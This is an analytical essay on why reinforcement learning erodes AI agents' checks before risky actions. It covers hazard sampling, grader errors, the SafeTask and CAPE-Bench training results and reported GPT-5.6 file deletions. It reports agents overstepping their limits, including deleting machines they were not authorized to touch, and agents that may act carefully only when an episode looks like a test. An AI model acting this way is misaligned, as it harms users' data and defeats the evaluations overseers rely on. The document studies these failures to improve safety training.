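Psychologists disagree about how much of this effect is due to sampling error rather than psychology. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalyzed the data and attributed the effect almost entirely to sampling error. Given the frequencies the students had actually seen, most of their choices fitted prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice in which people give rare events too much weight. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices. They agreed that small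 samples were the largest cause, but found that some of the effect remained when there was almost no sampling error. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) compared four explanations in one experiment, and only one of them, too few encounters with the rare event, had a significant effect by itself.

The sampling error also applies to training, because it follows from arithmetic alone. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent event, about 392 see the event less often than the expected two times, and only 323 see it more often. The same is true of rollouts. There is less reason to expect a language model to show the rest of the effect, which is psychological. The students also gave more weight to recent draws, since the later half of their samples predicted 75 percent of their choices and the earlier half predicted 59 percent. Under the simple exponential update rule,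 the order of rewards doesn't matter, so recency has no effect, although later training can overwrite what a real network learned earlier.

A different bias arises when a learner's choices determine what it samples next. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit even on a cold one. A learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly keeps testing the options it overrates and discovers those mistakes, but it stops testing the options it underrates, so those mistakes persist. This biases the learner against risky and unfamiliar options. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, later proved that the bias remains even if the learner still chooses the disfavored option, but less often. That version is closer to a language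 model, whose probabilities never reach zero.

On its own, the hot stove effect would favor caution, but the learners in these models keep an estimate of each option's value, and a policy gradient doesn't. If such a learner deletes folders without checking and has a disaster early on, it will avoid unchecked deletions and may never find out how rare the disaster was. A policy gradient compares the rewards of the rollouts just drawn, so an early disaster leaves no mistaken estimate behind. Without standardization, the average update has the right sign whatever happened before.

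The shortage of samples does carry over. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how excellent but unlikely rollouts become rarer during ordinary training, until the model hardly ever produces them. Checks can disappear in the same way after a long period without hazards. Suppose the model checks in 1 percent of rollouts and the hazard strikes one unchecked rollout in 10,000, independently. A direct comparison requires a group that contains both a check and a disaster, and only about one in 19,000 groups of eight rollouts does. Groups with a disaster but no check discourage acting unchecked, but they don't directly reinforce checking.

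Denrell and March found that slower adaptation weakens the bias but also keeps bad options in use for longer. This suggests training with smaller steps or larger batches while the model is still learning whether a check is useful.

### Long tasks

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failure over a long task, so a precaution that is wasteful in a short task can be worthwhile in a long one. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of error, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. A review at the start subtracts a total of 0.02 from the reward and cuts the error rate to 0.2 percent per step.

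| Steps | Success without review | Success with review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.980 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.905 | 0.300 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.670 | 0.536 |

In a one-step task, the review takes away more reward than it adds. In a ten-step task it adds almost four times as much as it takes away, and in a fifty-step task fifteen times as much. Training on mean reward alone would therefore reinforce the review in these longer tasks, even without risk aversion. The gain peaks at about 200 steps and then shrinks, because even reviewed attempts mostly fail in very long tasks.

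How the task is graded matters as much as its length. If the reward were the fraction of steps done correctly, the review would add 0.008 at any length, so it would never be worth 0.02.

The result also depends on one review covering the whole task. If every step needs its own review, the most reward worth giving up for each one falls with task length, from 0.008 in a one-step task to 0.006 in a fifty-step task. Each review is also worth more when other steps are reviewed, because preventing a failure at one step doesn't help if another step fails. In the fifty-step task, a single review adds 0.005 to the reward if no other step is reviewed and 0.007 if all the others are. If each review also takes 0.006 off the reward, a model that reviews nothing loses reward by adding one review, while a model that reviews every step loses reward by dropping one. Training could then preserve whichever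 habit the model started with.

These figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) starts from the same assumption. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability pᵗ, so its success rate stays above s for about ln s / ln p steps. For a success rate of 50 percent, cutting the error rate per step from 1 to 0.2 percent increases the task length a model can handle from 69 steps to 346.

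The researchers then tested the assumption by asking models to keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers, although the planted mistakes had little effect on models that reason at length before answering. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, preventing an early one is worth more than the table suggests.

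Other evidence suggests that the risk per step falls as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need for the task. In February 2026 Ord gave up this model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted success at length t to exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the time scale and k equals 1 if the failure rate is constant. For AI agents k was about 0.6, which means failures become less frequent later in a task. If this curve applies to steps, unreviewed success at fifty steps stays the same, and the review cuts the failure rate to a fifth throughout, then the gain at ten steps rises from 0.076 to 0.137 and the gain at 200 steps falls from 0.54 to 0.48. The review would then be worthwhile on shorter tasks, and extra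 length would add less to its benefit.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3 30B completed 22.2 percent of long tasks, below the 33.0 percent predicted from its success on short ones. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, but if errors only clustered in the same attempts, more attempts would be error-free and the success rate would be higher. The shortfall therefore implies that errors were also more frequent in the long tasks. However, the paper also reports that average success across ten models was no lower on very long tasks (52.1 percent) than on long ones (50.5 percent). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed, and the table is best read the same way.

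A review also has to change what the agent does next. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The decisive errors typically occurred early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs in which agents noticed a mistake and recovered, so it can't show how often reviews succeed.

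Longer tasks also make rare hazards easier to learn about. An agent that takes fifty risky actions per task, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, will have a disaster in about 5 percent of its tasks.

### Warning signs

A plant that can tell when a drought is coming doesn't have to hold back seeds every year. In 1967 Cohen extended his model to plants that observe something correlated with the coming season before they germinate. With the earlier numbers, a drought in one year out of five, a yield of 4 and a survival rate of 0.9 for dormant seeds, the best strategies are:

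| How often the cue is right | Seeds that germinate after a good sign | Seeds that germinate after a bad sign | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 74% | 74% | 1.89 |
| 60% | 82% | 65% | 1.92 |
| 90% | 97% | 11% | 2.43 |

The plant hedges nearly as much with the weak cue as it would with none, but with the strong cue it commits almost completely, whichever way the cue points. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann showed in 2010 that a cue can't increase the logarithm of long-run growth by more than the mutual information between the cue and the environment, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty. The plants in the table reach this limit. For the strong cue, the increase and the mutual information are both 0.25.

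An agent that maximizes mean reward should check whenever the probability of a hazard, given what it can see, exceeds c/L. For the disk-cleaning agent, with a premium c of 0.05 and a loss L of 1.5, that threshold is 3.3 percent. Suppose one folder in ten holds needed files, and the folder's name indicates which kind it is with 90 percent accuracy. The probability of a hazard is then 50 percent if the name indicates needed files and 1.2 percent if it doesn't, so the agent does best to check only after that warning. It earns 0.976 on average, compared with 0.95 if it always checks.

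If the name is right only 60 percent of the time, the probabilities are 14 and 7 percent. Both exceed the threshold, so the agent should always check. Once the cue is right more than about 76 percent of the time, the agent should check only after a warning. A reliable cue can also make checking worthwhile when the premium is high. At a premium of 0.20, checking every folder is not worthwhile because the premium exceeds the expected loss of 0.15, but checking after a 90 percent accurate warning still is.

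Conditional caution fails when the cue disappears. If the agent moves to computers where folder names carry no warning, and one folder in ten still holds needed files, it never checks. Its average reward falls to 0.85, the same as an agent that never learned to check. This problem would not be visible in the training reward, because the conditional agent scored higher in training than the one that always checked.

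Signs that a situation is a test can also be cues. Developers plant many of the hazards that appear in training, and those episodes may share features such as invented company names, unusually tidy folders or a suspiciously convenient trap. If hazards occur mainly in episodes that look staged, mean reward favors checking in those episodes and acting immediately in the rest. The agent would then be careful in a safety evaluation with the same features but careless with users. This could happen without any intent to deceive.

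A developer can test for such dependence by removing the cue, leaving the hazard in place and counting how often the agent still checks. The seed and folder calculations also suggest reducing this dependence by making the cue less reliable during training. Putting some hazards in ordinary-looking episodes, and some warnings on harmless folders, makes constant checking more worthwhile.

### Losses the grader misses

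Even a frequent hazard with a clear warning has no effect on training if the grader never records the loss. If it records only a fraction v of losses, the condition for reinforcing a check becomes vpL > c.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A grader that checked only for the copied code and a running server would record the failure but not the renamed account, and would have given the agent full marks if it had found the code anyway. Losses that appear after the episode, such as a missing file the user needs a week later, also don't affect the reward unless the developer arranges a later inspection.

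Graders also make mistakes about what they do record. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors in reinforcement learning. If a grader accepts wrong results at one fixed rate and rejects right ones at another, the difference in average reward between right and wrong results shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (rate of wrong acceptances) − (rate of wrong rejections)

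As long as J is positive, such errors often do little more than slow the learning of correct answers. In one study, a model trained with reversed rewards for 40 percent of the questions scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent when all the rewards were correct. However, another model collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed.

Checking is more vulnerable to such noise, because J shrinks the benefit of a check but usually not the penalty for it. A program can count tool calls or tokens exactly even when the grader of the final result is unreliable. Training then reinforces a check when JpL > c. Suppose a check carries a penalty of 0.05 and prevents a wrong result, worth 1, in one case out of ten. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model grader that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, so J is 0.502. With that grader,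 the expected benefit of the check falls from 0.1 to 0.0502, barely more than the penalty. With 40 percent of rewards reversed, the benefit falls to 0.02, and training removes the check while the model may still be learning to give correct answers.

Wrong acceptances particularly discourage checking, because catching a mistake earns nothing if the grader would have accepted it. In 28.5 percent of problems sampled from the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an automated search found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. Graders may also miss more errors as models improve. One that judged answers without a reference solution rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 percent of those from stronger ones. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how grader errors affect the training of agents, so applying these figures to agents is an extrapolation. The calculation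 with J covers only errors that the model can't influence, but Gupta and Joshi find that wrong acceptances do the most damage when a model can learn to provoke them.

### Showing hazards more often or weighting them more heavily

A developer can compensate for a hazard's rarity by planting it in more training tasks or by increasing its penalty. Multiplying either the frequency or the penalty by a hundred multiplies pL by a hundred, so both changes have the same effect on mean reward. But if the hazard strikes one unchecked rollout in 10,000, there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 such rollouts will contain no disaster, however large the penalty. If it strikes one in a hundred, they will contain about a hundred disasters. Group standardization also cancels most of the effect of a larger penalty, but it can't cancel the effect of a higher frequency.

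Showing the hazard more often makes the model more cautious than the hazard's real frequency justifies. A developer can avoid this by making the hazard a hundred times as frequent and dividing its penalty by a hundred, which keeps the expected loss the same. It also makes the total loss depend much less on chance. Over 10,000 unchecked rollouts, the standard deviation of that loss falls from about 100 percent of its average to about 10 percent. This works only if the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

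Neither method helps much if the model never attempts the careful behavior. In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed all high-risk cases from the fine-tuning examples, and the model never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30 percent of those cases, it chose emergency treatment in 21 percent of its attempts, but reinforcement learning still didn't reliably fix the weakness.

Drawing more rollouts per task is another way to make rare behavior appear. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N rollouts updates the model without containing a particular rare kind of correct rollout:

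(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Here μ is the probability that a rollout is correct, and τ is the probability that it is correct in the rare way, for example after a check. If μ is 50 percent and τ is 2 percent, 48 percent of groups of two produce an update without including the rare behavior, as do 84 percent of groups of eight, 52 percent of groups of 32 and 8 percent of groups of 128. The rate is highest of the four for groups of eight, a common size, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare behavior.

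Larger groups take more computation, so Plyusov and colleagues instead changed how much each group contributes to the update. Their method multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − success rate)^γ, where a larger γ reduces the influence of groups that mostly succeed. With groups of eight, it raised the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. The method can't reinforce a solution that appears in no rollout, but it can weaken the updates that make that solution less likely.

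The same weighting might protect checks. If a developer measured success separately from the penalty for tool calls, every rollout in a hazard-free group would count as a success, and the group's weight would be zero. Training on those groups would then stop discouraging checks, including useless ones. The mathematics experiments did not penalize checks, so they could not test either effect.

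## Caution before irreversible actions

Under the break-even rule, training on mean reward removes a check that lowers the reward by more than the expected loss it prevents. In November 2026 Dong and colleagues tested this on three open models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Every request was harmless in itself, but in about one in ten episodes a hidden fact made the obvious way of carrying it out destructive or unauthorized.

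In their two-choice toy problem, a policy trained with GRPO learned to take the risk, while one trained with TAP (tail-aware post-training), their risk-averse method, learned to choose the safe option. Whether language models with tools behave the same way is a harder question.

### Two sets of tasks with hidden hazards

A SafeTask agent works for a fictional business and must handle three to eight items, such as tables to retire or accounts to close. It can finish in two calls by processing all the items with one bulk command and then closing the job. The careful route takes a median of seven calls when there is no hazard. There are ten kinds of hazard, including a wildcard that matches more files than intended and an alias that points to the live system instead of a test copy.

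The request and the tool descriptions are the same whether or not the hazard is present, so the model can't learn to detect the hazard from them and must check every time to avoid it. A program computes the reward from the final state of the simulated system, so the model can't earn more by persuading a grader that it was careful.

Claude Sonnet wrote the tasks and Claude Opus reviewed them. Of 1,279 drafts for the main training batches, the reviewer rejected 515, about half of them because someone could have undone the supposed catastrophe. Dong and colleagues trained on 918 tasks and tested on 377 others, which had new scenarios but the same business areas and kinds of hazard.

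CAPE-Bench, which another research group built, consists of pairs of tasks that differ in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file or whether a deletion is reversible. That fact determines whether the requested action breaks a rule. The reward favors asking permission over doing nothing. An agent that asks, is refused and stops still earns 0.6 of the credit for the task, while one that does nothing loses 0.3.

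On CAPE-Bench, Dong and colleagues put the hazard in 40 percent of training episodes but weighted those episodes as if they made up only 10 percent. They also kept only the task types on which the untrained model was sometimes careful, which left four of sixteen for Qwen and seven for each of the other models. OLMo and Gemma first learned from examples that Qwen produced, 38 percent of which included a check or a request for permission. These steps gave the training some careful behavior to reinforce.

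### What happened to the checks

The table gives the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm. The second column of results is for untrained models with an added instruction to check before changing or deleting data. The fourth is for GRPO with a limit on the rate of harm, enforced by a penalty that grows as long as the agent exceeds the limit.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | Cautious instruction | GRPO | GRPO with harm limit | TAP |
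|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 66.5 |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 80.0 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 81.6 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 56.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 35.5 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 | 37.6 | 86.1 | 71.5 | 27.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 | 51.4 | 98.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 |

GRPO increased harm in all six cases. The increase is easiest to see on CAPE-Bench, because the untrained models were more cautious there. On SafeTask, the untrained models already caused harm in most hazardous episodes, and GRPO removed nearly all of the few checks they made.

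TAP's best result was on CAPE-Bench, where Qwen caused no harm after training and asked for permission first in almost every episode. Asking first is a useful habit, but the test covered only 32 pairs of tasks of four kinds, so the result shows that the model learned one precaution well in a narrow setting. On SafeTask, where the right precaution varies more, Qwen still caused harm in two thirds of the hazardous episodes. When Dong and colleagues ran each request 16 times at its normal hazard rate, the TAP model caused harm at least once for 59.8 percent of requests, compared with 81.2 percent before training and 87.0 percent after GRPO.

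The result for OLMo on SafeTask is weak. TAP reduced harm by only 3.2 percentage points, on about 750 hazardous test episodes and in a single training run. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if all the episodes were independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. The cautious instruction did slightly better than TAP, at 80.0 percent, without any training. But on CAPE-Bench the same instruction didn't help any of the three models.

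Dong and colleagues describe the version with a harm limit as close to plain GRPO. That is true on SafeTask, but on CAPE-Bench the limit lowered Gemma's harm from 98.6 to 67.6 percent without reducing the share of tasks it completed. Every model was still more harmful after training with the limit than before. The runs lasted only 40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on CAPE-Bench, so the growing penalty may have had too little time to take effect.

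An agent could also avoid harm by doing less, so the completion rates matter. These are the percentages of hazard-free episodes in which the agent finished the job:

| Benchmark and model | Before training | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 88.2 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 95.9 | 99.5 | 94.8 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 64.8 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
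| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 66.3 | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 85.0 | 98.7 | 96.1 |

Except for OLMo on CAPE-Bench, TAP stayed within about five points of GRPO or beat it. Agents trained with TAP mostly became safer by taking precautions rather than by abandoning the work. A smaller trial had similar results. It used the retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which a customer sometimes changes their mind before the agent makes a requested change. Qwen made the unwanted change in 51.2 percent of such episodes before training, 55.2 percent after GRPO and 3.1 percent after TAP. It completed slightly more tasks with TAP than with GRPO.

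Completion rates don't measure whether a model recognizes that none of its tools fits a request. On a separate test of this ability, Gemma's score fell from 50.8 to 37.5 percent after TAP, while GRPO raised it to 54.2 percent. Training that rewards extra calls before an action might also encourage pointless calls, though Qwen and OLMo showed no similar decline.

### An advantage for acting at once, by design

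GRPO fails because of how Dong and colleagues chose the tasks. They made acting at once earn more on average in both SafeTask and CAPE-Bench, by exactly 0.10 in CAPE-Bench. For SafeTask, they also required the careful route to be at least 0.25 better in the worst quarter of outcomes. Both benchmarks therefore contain only tasks in which acting at once is better on average but the careful route is better in the worst cases.

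That is a sensible way to test whether a training method responds to the average or to the worst cases, but the fees aren't based on measurements of users' time or patience. The study also has no matching set of language-model tasks in which checking raises the average reward. Such a set would be especially informative because group standardization can discourage a check even when it raises the average reward.

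The wording of the requests also favored speed. For Qwen and Gemma, every SafeTask request ended by telling the agent to "do it with as few tool calls as possible," so an agent that checked was, in a sense, ignoring the user. This can't be the main reason checks were rare, though, because OLMo's requests didn't include that instruction and it still caused harm in 84.8 percent of hazardous episodes before training.

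The tests with larger penalties are more revealing, because a larger penalty changes which behavior has the higher average. In the task with the retailer's price tables, multiplying the penalty for a catastrophe changes the comparison as follows:

| Penalty | Acting at once, average reward | Best safe route, average reward | Qwen's harm after GRPO, all SafeTask tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.64 | 99.7% |
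| Four times | 0.53 | 0.64 | 98.6% |
| Eight times | 0.25 | 0.64 | 94.3% |

At four times the penalty, checking first already earns a higher average reward than acting at once in this task. At eight times, the same should be true of most tasks in the benchmark. With a hazard in 8 percent of episodes and the median penalty of 0.70, multiplying the penalty by eight lowers the average reward for acting at once by another 0.39, which is more than its largest lead over checking in the benchmark, 0.30. A trainer that maximized mean reward would then have reinforced checking, but GRPO hardly did so for any of the three models.

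Dong and colleagues conclude that the objective has to change, because the trainer still compares behaviors by their mean reward when the penalty is larger. Their results fit at least as well with the narrower explanation that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels most of the larger penalty. To separate the two explanations, they needed a run with the larger penalty, unstandardized rewards and no risk aversion, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one.

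Without that run, the study supports the claim that standard GRPO erodes caution in these tasks, but not the stronger claim that any training on mean reward would. A developer might get much of TAP's benefit by setting a realistic penalty and leaving out the division.

A related experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would be so easy. Dong and colleagues also applied their risk-averse weighting to raw rewards at the original penalty. Under entropic risk, the safe route in the price-table task is then worth 0.64 and acting at once only 0.30, a much wider margin in favor of checking than quadrupling the penalty creates in the average reward. Harm on SafeTask nevertheless ended at 71.9 percent for Qwen, 90.8 for OLMo and 99.6 for Gemma, leaving OLMo and Gemma less safe than before training. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the differences between rewards shrinking as training proceeds.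 An objective that favors checking didn't reliably produce checks in 40 steps, and the missing run might have failed in the same way.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, except TAP's result for Qwen on SafeTask, which is an average of three. The direction of GRPO's effect is convincing because it is the same across three models and three benchmarks. The exact size of the gap between the remedies is much less certain.

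### Rewarding a coding agent for leaving edits alone

A developer who knows which precaution is missing can also reward it directly, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave a simulated user's conflicting edits alone. OpenAI also built a test of whether models preserve such edits. The LessWrong commentary *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that scores rose from 66 to 76 to 88 percent over three successive models, ending with GPT-5.3-Codex. That model's failure rate was half its predecessor's, 12 percent instead of 24, but as the commentary points out, it still acted destructively in about one case in eight.

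The result is encouraging, but the test covers almost the same situation that OpenAI trained on, so it doesn't show that the model became more careful about anything else, such as deleting a folder that no one has edited. The earlier ten-point rise also suggests that scores can improve without this training. At the same time, OpenAI added instructions to Codex telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing, and some of the improvement in actual use may come from those instructions.

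A model trained to respect a user's edits can still write a faulty delete command, as a Reddit user's experience with GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates. The user wanted a script to remove temporary Python folders, but a misplaced backslash caused it to delete a whole drive, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*.

### GPT-5.6 and actions beyond the user's intent

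In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of models with Sol as the largest and Terra and Luna as cheaper versions. Earlier models had run with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting data. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company explains that it instead trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without those instructions, while making it more autonomous. Scores on the destructive-action test were slightly lower than before:

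| Model | Preserved the user's data | Preserved the data and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

For Sol, failures to preserve data rose from 12 to 17 percent. Because the training and the use of cautious instructions both changed between the two models, we can't tell from these figures which change was responsible. Sol did about as well as its predecessor at asking for confirmation during computer use, where a written policy lists the actions that require it. It scored 98 percent for financial transactions and 99 percent for high-stakes messages.

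OpenAI found a clearer difference in work where no such list exists. It cut off real internal coding sessions partway and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue them, with a simulator supplying the results of their commands. The simulated sessions were fairly realistic. When an AI judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

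A monitoring model then graded each continuation for severity. Sol's continuations more often reached the third of four levels, which covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored actual internal use. It describes the absolute rates as low and observed no action at the fourth level, which it reserves for steps in a broader misaligned plan.

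In one case, a user had authorized Sol to delete virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server) numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked. Instead of asking, it ran the cleanup on machines 5, 6 and 7, stopping active processes and removing working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. The missing names were already a warning, and answering a question would have taken the user a few seconds.

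OpenAI attributes such behavior to the model's eagerness to finish and its tendency to read instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly prohibit. It suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort, and has found the effects stronger when the system's instructions emphasize persistence. It advises users to supervise the model's work, particularly over long sessions.

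A model might also be careless because it mistakes real work for an exercise. OpenAI raises this possibility in general terms but found very little reasoning about tests or grading in the simulated coding sessions. Sol's written reasoning therefore gives this explanation little support, although a model might hold such a belief without writing it down.

### The July deletions and the repairs

Users began publicly reporting lost files within days of the release. An agent erased most of Matt Shumer's home directory, and the developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database. Сизов (2026) recounts in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that a third developer, Joey Kudish, lost files but had backups. That redundancy, which usually goes unused, made his loss an annoyance rather than a disaster.

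Willison reproduces OpenAI's explanation of how the deletions most commonly happened. On many computers, a variable called HOME stores the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to redefine HOME to point to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. It said deletions were extremely rare but shouldn't happen even with the protections off, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

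Most of the first fixes were outside the model. Techzine reports that OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives and steered users toward safer permission settings. A July 16 update to the Codex software also widened its detection of dangerous commands. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the software already recognized the usual form of the command that deletes a folder and everything in it, and that the update added alternative spellings and indirect versions.

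By August, Codex was verifying the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). A summary in Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also lists as remedies an instruction not to reuse system variables such as HOME and further reinforcement learning against destructive behavior. If that second-hand account is right, OpenAI considered training at least part of the solution. But developers can use training to correct a fault whatever its source, so this wouldn't show that training caused the problem.

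### Did training cause the deletions?

The July deletions may be SafeTask on a larger scale, with a model that learned to skip checks because they lowered its reward. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. OpenAI trained for more autonomy, the new model went beyond users' intentions more often, and training that rewards finished tasks would tend to make a model persistent. But OpenAI hasn't published how it rewarded speed, tool calls or completed work, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether a check was worthwhile in that training.

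The typical deletion also differs from a SafeTask failure, in which the agent doesn't check the state of the business's system, where the danger lies. The danger in the July cases came from the agent's own command. The model may not have predicted that the command would reach the home directory, in which case it never weighed a precaution against a risk. The case of the virtual machines is closer to a failure of caution, because the agent had identified the named machines as missing and carried on.

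However, poor skill and lack of caution are harder to separate than that contrast suggests. An agent that printed the full path before each deletion would have caught the mistaken variable, the misplaced backslash and many other slips. Checking protects against the agent's own errors as well as against hidden facts. If training had made that habit less common, the same rate of slips would destroy more data.

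Other models made similar mistakes before GPT-5.6. In December 2025, a deletion command from Anthropic's Claude Code listed three project folders and then, by accident, the symbol for the user's entire home directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of the log. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of GPT-5.4 says they asked it to remove unnecessary files from one project and lost 700 gigabytes from across the drive. Such reports continue with newer models. In lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user puts the damage done by GPT-6 Sol at more than $10,000. These cases show that the problem isn't limited to one round of training, but we can't tell from them whether it became more common, because there is no count of how many deletions went well. A popular model that people trust with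 full access will generate more reports than an obscure one with the same error rate.

At least one deletion resulted from a software error rather than a model's lack of caution. On August 4, a Windows user asked Codex to review the records of earlier sessions and lost their entire home directory. Vaughan's *Data as Code* (2026) traces the destructive command to Codex's safety instructions. A session record contained a copy of them, and the program that runs commands ran the stored text as code. A sandbox could have contained the damage, but better training probably would not have prevented it.

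OpenAI could get stronger evidence by running its destructive-action test on versions of GPT-5.6 saved before, during and after reinforcement learning, with the same instructions each time, and counting how often each version inspects a target before deleting it. Only OpenAI can make this comparison. Dong and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison of this kind, but with small models on tasks designed so that checking was not worthwhile. OpenAI's existing evidence covers models that people use, but it compares releases that differ in several ways.

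Training an agent inside a sandbox may keep it from learning to check its target before deleting files. OpenAI confines Codex to the user's current project by default, and users can switch this off. If training takes place in a similar sandbox, a command aimed at the home directory fails, and the agent may lose no more reward than it would for any other failed command. L in the break-even rule is then close to zero, and training gives the agent almost no reason to check. The agent would then lack the habit when a user switched the sandbox off, which is when most of the July deletions occurred. Whether this happened with GPT-5.6 is unknown. A developer can avoid the problem by training on disposable copies of a full system, where a mistaken deletion succeeds and the reward reflects the loss.

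## Verifying one's own work

A model can guard against its own mistakes by checking its work, for example by substituting an answer back into an equation or running a new function on a few inputs.

A check improves the result only if it can detect the error and the model then corrects it. Suppose a result is wrong with probability p, the check detects a wrong result with probability q, and the model then repairs it with probability a. A check can also do harm, so let f be the probability that it leads the model to spoil a right result. If a right result earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, checking raises the average reward when

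pqa − (1 − p)f > c

where c is the premium. If 40 percent of results are wrong, the check detects half of them and the model repairs half of those, checking adds 0.10 to the average reward. If it also spoils 5 percent of the right results, it takes away 0.03, so the highest premium worth paying is 0.07. When the model performs checks but never acts on them, a is zero and the premium buys nothing.

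### Audits that change nothing

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tested the effect of having a coding agent audit its own work. The agent, built on a 30-billion-parameter model, tried to fix 500 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. After submitting a fix, it made up to three audit passes, in which it could reread the code, run tests and revise the fix. It received no feedback from the official grader.

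Between 78 and 85 percent of the audit passes changed no code. The auditing agent fixed 184 bugs, while an agent that made one attempt and stopped fixed 189. The difference of five could easily be due to chance, but the auditing agent took 4.6 times as many steps.

An audit should leave a correct fix alone, so not all of the audits that changed nothing were failures. But only 37 percent of the final fixes were correct, so even if every audit of a correct fix changed nothing, about two thirds or more of the audits of wrong fixes must also have changed nothing. The count doesn't distinguish audits that missed the fault from those that found it but left it. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents did not use available evidence of the error.

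The agent's tests were also poor at detecting errors. Before any further training, the model ran tests in 92 percent of its attempts, but the median test it wrote contained no assertions, the statements that make a test fail when a value is wrong.

One remedy is to check the agent's test itself. In another procedure, Mohsin and colleagues ran the test twice, once with the fix in place and once with it removed. A test that passed both times did not detect the bug, so it earned no credit. A search over several possible fixes solved 52.8 percent of the bugs with this comparison and 47.4 percent without it.

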